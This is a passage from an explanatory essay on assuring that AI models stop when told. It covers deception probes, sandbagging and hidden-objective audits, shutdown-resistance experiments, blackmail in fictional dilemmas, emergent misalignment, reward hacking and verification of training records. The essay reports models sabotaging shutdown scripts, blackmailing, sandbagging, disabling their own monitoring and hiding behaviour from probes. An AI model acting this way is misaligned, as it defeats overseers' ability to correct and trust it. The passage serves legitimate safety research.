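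A probe trained to detect deception may instead detect something that accompanied deception in the training examples. Suppose the model's activations contain two relevant numbers. The first is 1 when the model is asserting something it represents as false, and the second is 1 when the prompt has told it to lie. If researchers told the model to lie in every deceptive example and in none of the honest ones, the pairs are all (1, 1) for deception and (0, 0) for honesty. A probe that reads only the second number then classifies every training example correctly. But it would classify a lie told without instructions, (1, 0), as honest and a truthful answer given despite an instruction to lie, (0, 1), as deceptive.

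*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, much more than the choice of training data or of the layer to read. Different probes also detected different kinds of deception. Choosing the best single probe raised a score called AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception, with the results already known, raised it by 0.108. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

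The study recommends matching the probe to the threat, which is sensible where the threat is known. This is hard to do for R. A model that stops because it expects a test may say nothing false, so a probe for lying could correctly find no lie. The probe would have to detect that the model stopped because it expected a test, but a classifier that reads activations at one moment shows only what they contain.

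*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested whether probes could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during evaluation. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models. Two did badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. A deception probe correctly flagged one of them, but the harmless habits also triggered probes, so those probes were detecting something at best related to deception.

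How often a probe raises false alarms or misses deception depends on where its user sets the threshold, so an AUC does not determine either rate. Taylor and colleagues had too few models to estimate them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 coding conversations with their own tool, which looks for test recognition, giving a rough false-alarm rate of 4%. With so few conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, but even 4% is enough to show the difficulty any detector of rare behaviour faces.

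Suppose a developer runs a detector with that false-alarm rate on a million conversations, one in a thousand of which involves real deception, and the detector catches 90% of the deceptive ones.

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 39,960 | 959,040 |

Only 900 of the 40,860 flagged conversations, or 2.2%, are deceptive, so a single flag is weak evidence against the model. The detector can still be worth having because it reduces the number of conversations a person would have to read by about 96%.

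For reviewers deciding whether to approve a model, the detector's misses matter more than its false alarms. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that a model defers only in tests, and the same false-alarm rate applies to whole models. If the detector misses 10% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If it misses half, the chance falls only to 0.5%, and if it misses 96%, a clean result changes nothing. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which the table assumed to be 90%.

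### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Blind audits can measure how often auditors miss a problem, because the organisers know what is wrong with the model and the auditors do not. Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known one in March 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its hidden objective. It first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study claimed that the networks that score AI answers during training all share 52 biases, from scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate to scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. As a result, it tried to earn high scores even at the user's expense.

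Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams of human auditors found the model's concealed objective. This shows that people can discover a hidden reason for a model's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. An auditor who noticed unwanted chocolate in a recipe could easily have concluded only that the cooking advice was faulty.

Later work casts doubt on how much of such success comes from the weights. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced AI agents that investigate a model using methods such as chatting with it and analysing data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded on the Haiku model when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented study, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left the study out. The autoencoder may have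 served largely to find incriminating documents in the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their own tool only on general text. Agents that had this tool and could talk to the model sometimes found the root cause without access to its training data. Typically, an agent provoked one of the odd habits, and the tool described the activations as a case of known biases in scoring networks. This is the clearest case so far in which an auditor used a model's internals to find a reason it could not look up. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without the training data.

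Two details weaken it as a model for real audits. First, the researchers read the layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature, and when they trained the tool on a later layer, it found no mention of scoring networks. An auditor facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to read. Second, when agents could search the first-stage training documents, a plain text search worked well and the new tool did not help.

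### The audits of 2026

AuditBench extends the method to 56 models built from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled the behaviour in each model using either documents describing it or example conversations. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

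| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all work without using the model's internals. Five tools that do use internals raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On models with stronger training against confession, the internal tools did slightly worse than conversation alone.

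Inspecting internals did help in particular cases. With conversation alone, the agent discovered in 1 of 16 runs that one type of model was biased against AI regulation. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But with two of the outside methods, it succeeded in 15.

Another hidden behaviour resembles the problem with R more closely because it depended on who was asking. These models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users from Anthropic, and from this the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one type of model and 14 of 16 for another. A similar method might reveal a model that stops only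 under supervision, if its training had contained many supervised scenes.

These percentages measure the ability to find a fault in a model that has one. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and an agent that made nine wrong guesses still got full credit if its tenth was right. Taylor and colleagues' contest was harder because it included harmless models. In 160 hours, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, mainly because they relied too much on conversations that looked suspicious. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

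The audit by Treutlein and colleagues was much more successful. A human auditor with an automated assistant correctly classified three saboteurs and two harmless models within two hours. They relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning in about 2,100 test conversations and did not inspect internals. The assistant alone identified only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of other conversations obscured the incriminating ones. None of the saboteurs was trying to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues name models that conceal sabotage or recognise tests as the obvious next difficulties. R would most need evidence from a model's internals in those cases.

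### Diagnosing why some models resisted shutdown

One dispute about deference has already been about why models behaved as they did. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged it even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they were given that instruction.

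A desire to survive could explain the sabotage, but so could conflicting instructions, since the models had been asked both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found that the model's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as the main goal. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

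Unclear instructions explain Gemini's resistance well in this setting, and this explanation follows the logic of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The researchers work on interpretability, but they needed only the prompt and the written reasoning to make the diagnosis.

Ambiguous instructions alone do not explain shutdown resistance in every model. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes a prompt from Palisade that put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put the most important instructions. Ambiguity alone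 would not predict either result, but neither result shows a desire to survive.

In 2026 researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported models that protected other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a good history with. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) also reports a Google DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. If so, pressure to finish a task cannot explain the models' behavior, though they could still have been imitating loyalty in stories they had read.

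It is also unclear how much can be inferred from the evidence about future models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but distinguishes this from the claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It adds that most results for twelve of the thirteen models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

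For R, the Gemini experiment leaves one ambiguity that inspecting the model's internals might resolve. A prompt that insists on the priority of shutdown makes the instruction clearer, but it also makes the scene look more like a test of shutdown. The same improvement would appear whether the model had understood the instruction or recognised the test. Suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested, while keeping the clearer prompt, would separate the two explanations. Developers do not always find the cause of a model's behaviour. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had no "satisfying explanation" for agents that had weakened their own monitoring.

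### Nanda's argument and its critics

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems (*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, 2025). Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no independent record of what a model is doing to check the results against, and failing to find deception does not show that it is absent. Nanda is no more optimistic about judging behaviour alone, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get round the tests.

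Amodei makes the opposing case that reading a model's internals might let people systematically block all the tricks that defeat its safeguards. From outside, people can discover these tricks only by chance. An auditor who asks a deceptive model whether it recognised a test also has to rely on the model's honesty. The tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead learns to report whatever helps rebuild the model's activations, so its reports may be honest even when the model's would not be. The researchers concede that some information may be hard to put into words, such as the trigger for a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model.

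The two sides disagree more about how much confidence inspecting a model's internals can justify than about what to do in practice. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", and he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* also criticises the double standard of rejecting behavioural methods for their flaws while treating interpretability as the one true path.

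A portfolio of methods helps only to the extent that the methods fail independently, as with the two networks that read runway signs. AuditBench gives some reason to fear that behavioural and internal methods fail together. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess. The training targeted only what the models said, but the stronger version also removed the advantage of the tools that read activations. Something that keeps a model from revealing its reasons in conversation may also partly hide them from inspection.

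A correct finding about a model's internals may still fail to persuade people. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubts that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had probes that were right about one sandbagger, but the team did not trust them because they were too hard to interpret and validate. A regulator would find it even harder to use a score from such a method as grounds for refusing a model with a perfect record. Internal evidence is therefore most useful when it leads to a trial that anyone can repeat, such as interrupting the model under conditions in which it will not stop.

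### What would settle the matter

A decisive audit for R would include many models that stop on command in every ordinary test. Some would respond to authority, and others to hidden conditions of the kinds that could also test a coverage criterion. The auditors would not know how many of each there were, and they would fix their methods, including which layers to read, before they began. One group of auditors could only converse with the models, a second could also inspect the internals, and a third would also have the training data. Comparing the groups would show what the internals contributed.

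The number of models matters as much as the design. By the 3/*n* rule, catching all of 30 models with a bad reason for stopping would support a miss rate below about 10%, and supporting a bound of 1% would require catching all of 300. The models would also have to differ substantially. Variants of one network with similar training could all be easy to read for the same reason, so a long run of successes would support less than the formula suggests.

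Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a network, while a disposition that develops gradually may leave more scattered traces. The best remedy is to use faults that nobody planted. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led them to suspect that some training examples had translated questions but untranslated answers, and they later found such examples in the data. Other auditors could attempt the same diagnosis without knowing the answer. The equivalent for R would be a model that, in real use, ignored an instruction to stop for a reason its developer had since confirmed independently.

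## Does knowing how a model was trained show what disposition it has?

When Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, investigators found the cause in its training data, but only after the fault had appeared and they had a good idea of what to look for. For design assurance, a reviewer would have to reason in the opposite direction, studying the record of a model's data, objectives and training stages and concluding, before anything went wrong, that the model is disposed to defer. Learning assurance can provide that record, but people disagree about how much a reviewer can infer from it.

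Engineers make this kind of inference about welds. An inspector cannot measure the strength of a finished weld without breaking it, so engineers qualify the procedure. They make sample joints with a recorded metal, current and speed, bend and pull the samples until they break, and accept later joints made within the same limits. Programmers similarly trust a compiler because other people have checked its output on many programs with known settings.

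Engineers can infer a weld's strength from the welding settings because the same settings reliably produce much the same joint, and because enough sample joints have been broken to know how strong it is. To infer from a training record that a model is deferential, a developer would need training that reliably produces the same disposition, and a way to find out what disposition the sample models had.

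### Many dispositions fit one set of rewards

Training scores depend on what a model does, so two models that stop for different reasons can earn the same scores throughout training. Suppose only three conditions could matter: whether the person is authorised, whether anyone is watching, and whether the task is nearly finished. A rule for stopping must then cover eight combinations. If someone was watching in every training conversation, training settles whether to stop in four of them and leaves the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the training record. One is to stop whenever the person is authorised, and another is to stop only when the person is authorised and someone is watching.

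Adding unwatched conversations would remove that ambiguity, but others would remain. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. If training covered 1,000 of them, more than 16 million rules would still fit the training data, because a model could behave either way in each of the remaining 24.

Training is more likely to produce some of these rules than others, because networks learn some kinds of rule more readily. A reviewer who understood these tendencies well could dismiss most of the 16 million. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody understands these tendencies well enough yet, and that a developer can get the wrong rule even when the training data favour the right one.

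Their argument comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has a slightly higher average error, ℓₛ, than a complex, aligned one, ℓ꜀. Each solution also has a complexity, λ. With *n* training examples, Bayesian statistics favours the simple solution as long as, approximately,

*n* / ln *n* < (λ꜀ − λₛ) / (ℓₛ − ℓ꜀)

If the complexities differ by 100 and the errors by 0.01, the right-hand side is 10,000, and the simple solution is favored until there are about 117,000 examples. For R, the two solutions might differ only when nobody is watching. If such cases were ten times rarer in the data, the difference in error would fall to 0.001, and the simple solution would be favored until there were about 1.4 million examples.

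Developers do not train networks using Bayesian statistics, so these figures are only illustrative. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which small transformers behaved as the theory suggests, first approaching a simpler solution and then settling on a more complex one that fitted the data better. Extending that result to a commercial language model would be a large step.

The result also depends on the model that the developer started from. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard formula for the ideal outcome of reward-based training:

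final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. If stopping earns a reward 1 higher than carrying on, and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of stopping by e⁴, or about 55. A model that stopped 10% of the time would then stop 86% of the time, while one that stopped 0.1% of the time would reach only 5%. A reviewer who knew every reward but not the starting model could not tell these cases apart. The starting model comes from training on the huge body of text, and nobody has recorded how that text affects stopping.

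Two training methods can produce the same behaviour but different mechanisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined models in which researchers had planted known behaviours. For one behaviour, the researchers repeated three training methods with data generated by a different process. The behaviour became harder to read from the activations in every case, and the ranking of the methods changed. A record of only the method and the intended behaviour would have omitted how the data was generated, which affected the result.

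### Training on reasons

Some of the best evidence about what developers can infer from training data comes from a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged their work, for example to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from its original training text.

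They concluded that the misbehaviour was largely due to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the dilemmas involved an agent using tools. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing science fiction. Further training with rewards for harmless conduct reduced the misbehaviour, which was evidence against the idea that the rewards had caused it.

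A reviewer could have noticed before release that the safety data contained almost no tool use, just as a reviewer of the runway network could notice missing night images. That gap would have justified a warning, but not a prediction of blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried different remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages below are averages over three tests, which gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

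| Additional training data | Amount, in word fragments | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The model declines to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

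The second row is surprising because the model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do, yet its conduct improved only a little. The last row is more surprising, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. A reviewer ranking the data sets in advance would probably have put the advice data last.

The test results also overstated the effect of some of the training. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit, in which the model trained on advice scored best overall. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

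Kutasov and colleagues think that training on the test fixes a symptom but not the broader problem. The count of rules above suggests how this could happen. The test-like dilemmas all give the AI a strong goal and an obvious unethical way to reach it. "Do not harm people to reach a goal" fits every example, but so does "decline when the story offers an obvious unethical shortcut", and the second rule gives no guidance in situations that look different. Advice about varied problems is harder to reproduce with such a shallow rule, because the model has to write out the considerations as well as the decision. However, Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their findings.

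Training a model on reasons leaves fewer dispositions consistent with its training, because the reasons are scored too. But a model could learn to write good reasons without acting on them. After Anthropic trained models on documents about its constitution, which states how Claude should behave, the models described their own beliefs differently from "Claude's" beliefs. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. However, models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training affected more than how they described themselves.

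The details of the advice data also mattered a great deal. An AI model had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to follow the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misaligned conduct rose to 19%. A training record that described both versions as "advice in line with the constitution" would have been accurate but of almost no use in predicting this difference.

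A reviewer who searched a training record for alarming instructions could flag entries that improved the model's behavior. In one experiment, the prompts told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but the training answers showed it behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues report that these prompts made the training more effective at reducing misalignment, because the model had to learn to behave well despite them.

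Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which came from testing many data sets and choosing the best. A record of well-intended training is therefore weak evidence of a model's disposition by itself, even at the company that reported the successes. Lindsey says one reason the company needs interpretability now is to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

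Targeted training can generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents found these methods by repeatedly training models and measuring the results. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced methods that did less well. This suggests that experts cannot yet reliably tell from a training plan how well it will work.

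### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A reviewer of the training record would have seen thousands of programs with security holes and predicted that the model would write more of them, but before the experiment was published, hardly anyone would have had grounds to predict the other behavior.

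Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting bad training examples with good ones can hide the resulting misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a prompt asked it to format its answer like Python code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

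Their experiment with recipes may be more instructive for deference. They trained models on thousands of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip. An evaluator who did not know about the recipes would have had no reason to mention fish in the test questions, and the model's accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness was unchanged.

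A reviewer who used the training record to compare the poisoned recipes with the harmless ones would have noticed the fish and could have asked for trials that mentioned the sea. A record can therefore help an evaluator of R guess which conditions might matter. If all the examples of stopping came from supervised conversations, the evaluator would have reason to vary supervision in the trials.

The training record would not supply a complete list of triggers, though. In a large data set, bad examples differ from good ones in many ways, and some triggers are hard to guess even from the data. To reduce emergent misalignment, developers can use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable there, so the model is less likely to learn it as normal behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could itself become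 a trigger, and so could a harmless prompt of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning.

Broad misalignment can also start with reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, it might make a program pass its tests without making it work. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack could make a model misaligned more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later training on human feedback left some of that misalignment in place in particular contexts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that reward hacking generalises widely.

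Reviewers could have foreseen part of this. The code that checks answers and awards scores is ordinary software, so reviewers can look for loopholes in it and fix them before training starts. They could have predicted that a model would exploit a loophole they found, but they could not have learned from the record that cheating on programming tasks would affect how the model behaved elsewhere.

The hardest case for a reviewer is data with nothing visibly wrong. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, even if that output is unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher that prefers owls could pass on that preference through lists of numbers. The effect depends on both models starting from the same initial weights. A reviewer could read every number and find no reference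 to owls, so the only warning in the record would be the name of the model that generated the lists.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a related problem in Google's Gemini, which may have a different cause. A version of Gemini trained only on example answers was confused about dates and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Both traits came largely from the teacher model that had written the examples. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the traits, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not.

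This is a problem for traceability. If a faulty line of code causes a failure, deleting or correcting that line should prevent the failure. Here the researchers had the data and could retrain the model, but they still don't know which examples carried the traits. Their finding does give reviewers one practical rule, which is to record which model wrote each training example and audit that model too.

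### Predicting what a model will learn

To make a training record into evidence, researchers need tools that connect it to the finished model. Bhalla and colleagues have come closest to doing this before training begins. They studied preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. Their method has four main steps:

1. Run both answers through the starting model and record which features they activate, using a sparse autoencoder.
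2. Group features that tend to occur together.
3. Find the groups that are more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, overall or for a particular kind of prompt.
4. Predict that training will make the model express those groups more.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. It compared the changes the method predicted with the actual changes after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9) for groups of features across the data set, and 58% for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. Many of those prompt groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

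One of the method's safety predictions was that Dolci would make the model more willing to answer harmful requests, and it did. *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), by Goodfire, which is building the method into a product, traces this partly to preferred answers that went along with a harmful request because it was framed as fiction. Another prediction concerned flattery. Overall flattery barely changed, but the trained model praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. An ordinary evaluation would probably have missed this, because few evaluators would think to test for it.

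This is progress towards using data as evidence, but it has two limits for R. First, Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from the same data set, so the high figures do not show that the method can predict conduct in situations the data left out. Second, the method predicts what a model will express more often. If all the examples of stopping were supervised, the method might show that they belonged to one group of prompts, which would alert a reviewer to the gap, but it would not predict which of the 16 rules the model would learn.

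Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly address the first limit in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that a model's activations on test questions, recorded before narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The test questions were unlike the training data, so something about the starting model helps determine where the misalignment appears.

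Data attribution usually works in the other direction, from a finished model's output to the examples responsible for it. An influence function estimates how the output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. For an example *z* and an output score *f*, the estimate is

influence(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(*z*)

where ∇ℓ(*z*) is the change in weights that would increase the error on *z* fastest, ∇*f* is the corresponding direction for the output, and *H* describes how the total error curves around the final weights. A model with a billion weights has an *H* with 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

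An estimate can be checked by retraining the model without the example, but this is practical only for small models or short training runs. The formula also assumes small changes. This matters because, as the Gemini result shows, a trait can survive the removal of every example that seems responsible. For R, influence functions could suggest which texts made a model more likely to stop in a given conversation, and a reviewer could check whether those texts concerned authority or supervision. This would be a useful lead, but a trial would be needed to confirm it.

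### Following and repeating the training

A developer who saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals during training, can find out when a trait appeared. Kutasov and colleagues started with four versions of a small Claude model that had received different early training, and tested them repeatedly during reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage to the end. Testing only the final models would not have shown whether the advantage was growing or about to disappear.

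*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to explain changes between checkpoints. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average *w*)

where *z* records whether an answer shows the trait, and *w* is how strongly training reinforces that answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers take one more step after an instruction to stop, and training gives those answers a weight of 1.5, compared with 1 for the rest, because they finish more tasks. The covariance is 0.08 and the average weight is 1.1, so the trait rises by about 7 percentage points, to 27%. Nobody rewarded the model for ignoring the instruction. The trait increased because it accompanied something that earned a reward.

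The equation tracked such changes very well in a toy model that stores a probability for each answer, and the researchers then tested it on small language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) presents a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

These methods can reveal that training is rewarding a bad habit before the habit becomes common. They work less well for a disposition that never shows during training. If every training conversation is supervised, a disposition to stop only under supervision has the same covariance as a disposition to respect authority. Measuring traits in the activations as well as in the answers might distinguish the two dispositions, if researchers know what to measure.

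Repeating the training with different random seeds (the starting numbers for its random choices) is the closest equivalent to making several sample welds. Dubiński and colleagues trained three models for most of their mixtures of insecure code and good conversation, and six for some. On some questions, misalignment was higher with a moderate share of insecure code than with a larger one, and the six runs showed that this was not just chance.

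Six runs are still few for assurance. Even if all six models responded to authority, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would produce a different disposition would be 39%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs with the same result, which is feasible for brief additional training of a small model but hardly for the full training of a leading one.

Some evidence suggests that training results are fairly repeatable. Zhang and colleagues changed the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but became less broadly misaligned, and found no strong example. If this holds more widely, it may matter less in practice that many rules fit the data, because training repeatedly produces similar ones, though a reviewer would still have to find out which rules those are.

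### Showing that the record is true

The discussion so far assumes that the training record is accurate, but a regulator might not want to take the developer's word for it. Cryptography can help. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the training data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data later. During training, the developer also publishes a hash of each checkpoint and records the random seeds. An inspector can then pick stretches of training at random, rerun each one from its starting checkpoint, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

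Suppose training consists of 1,000 stretches and the developer has falsified ten. An inspector who reruns 50 stretches picked at random has about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten, and rerunning 300 raises that to about 97%. If the developer falsified only one, rerunning 300 gives a 30% chance of catching it. The inspector must also allow for small rounding differences between machines, which gives a dishonest developer a little room to hide changes.

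A zero-knowledge proof would be stronger. The developer would prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that a training procedure applied to the data behind the published hash produced these weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training, so demonstrations have used networks much smaller than commercial language models.

Either method would establish only that the training record was true. Even with perfect proof that a model had trained on poisoned fish recipes, no one could have predicted how it would answer a question about a fishing trip. Until people can infer a model's disposition from its training record, proof of training mainly helps investigators after an incident.

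Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think inferring a model's disposition from its training will require a science of how patterns in data shape the structure inside a model. Existing results concern small systems. For example, small language models learn which words commonly follow one another before they learn to match nested brackets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to extend this work until developers can choose training data based on the structure it will produce in a model.

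The first objection they consider is that developers have got this far by trial and error and can continue that way. They reply that early steam engines also came from tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to dangerous pressures. The second is that networks may be too complicated for such a science, in which case effort would be better spent on guards. They admit that the understanding safety requires may be unattainable. The comparison with steam is fair as a warning about extreme conditions, but welding shows that engineers can qualify a process without a complete theory if they can test enough samples.

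### Predictions registered before training

Researchers could settle the dispute by asking people to make predictions from a training record and checking whether they are right. The researchers would assemble many training plans for models that stop when told. In some, supervision would accompany every example of stopping. In others, supervision and stopping would vary independently, or the bad examples would share a feature that nobody had chosen deliberately, as happens in real data.

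Forecasters would receive the starting model, the data, the scoring rules and the order of the training stages. Before training, they would register a probability with a third party for each of several hundred statements, such as "this model stops in at least 99% of unsupervised trials". A separate team would train each model with several seeds and test it in situations absent from its training data. The testers could remove the signs of supervision because the researchers would have designed them, which is much harder with a commercial model.

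A standard score for the forecasts is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it did not. If 20% of the statements were true, someone who knew only that figure and answered 20% every time would score 0.16. Forecasters with the training records would have to score well below that. To show that the records add anything to testing, the forecasters would also have to do better than a second group who had no records but could see the results of ordinary tests on the trained models.

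Bhalla and colleagues have shown that parts of this are already possible, since they derived predictions from data and then trained the model to check them. Predictions about conditions the data never separated are harder. Success with those would also have a limited range at first, because a developer who changed to a different starting model would probably have to repeat the forecasts and the tests, just as welding engineers who change to a different metal have to make and break new samples.

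## What an assurance case for deference can claim today

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before anyone can settle what trials, training records and internal inspection show about its disposition. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. It sets out the reasons for such a decision so that other people can check them. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. DO-178C lists the evidence a developer must produce, whereas whoever writes an assurance case can choose the evidence but has to explain why it is enough.

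### Claims, arguments and defeaters

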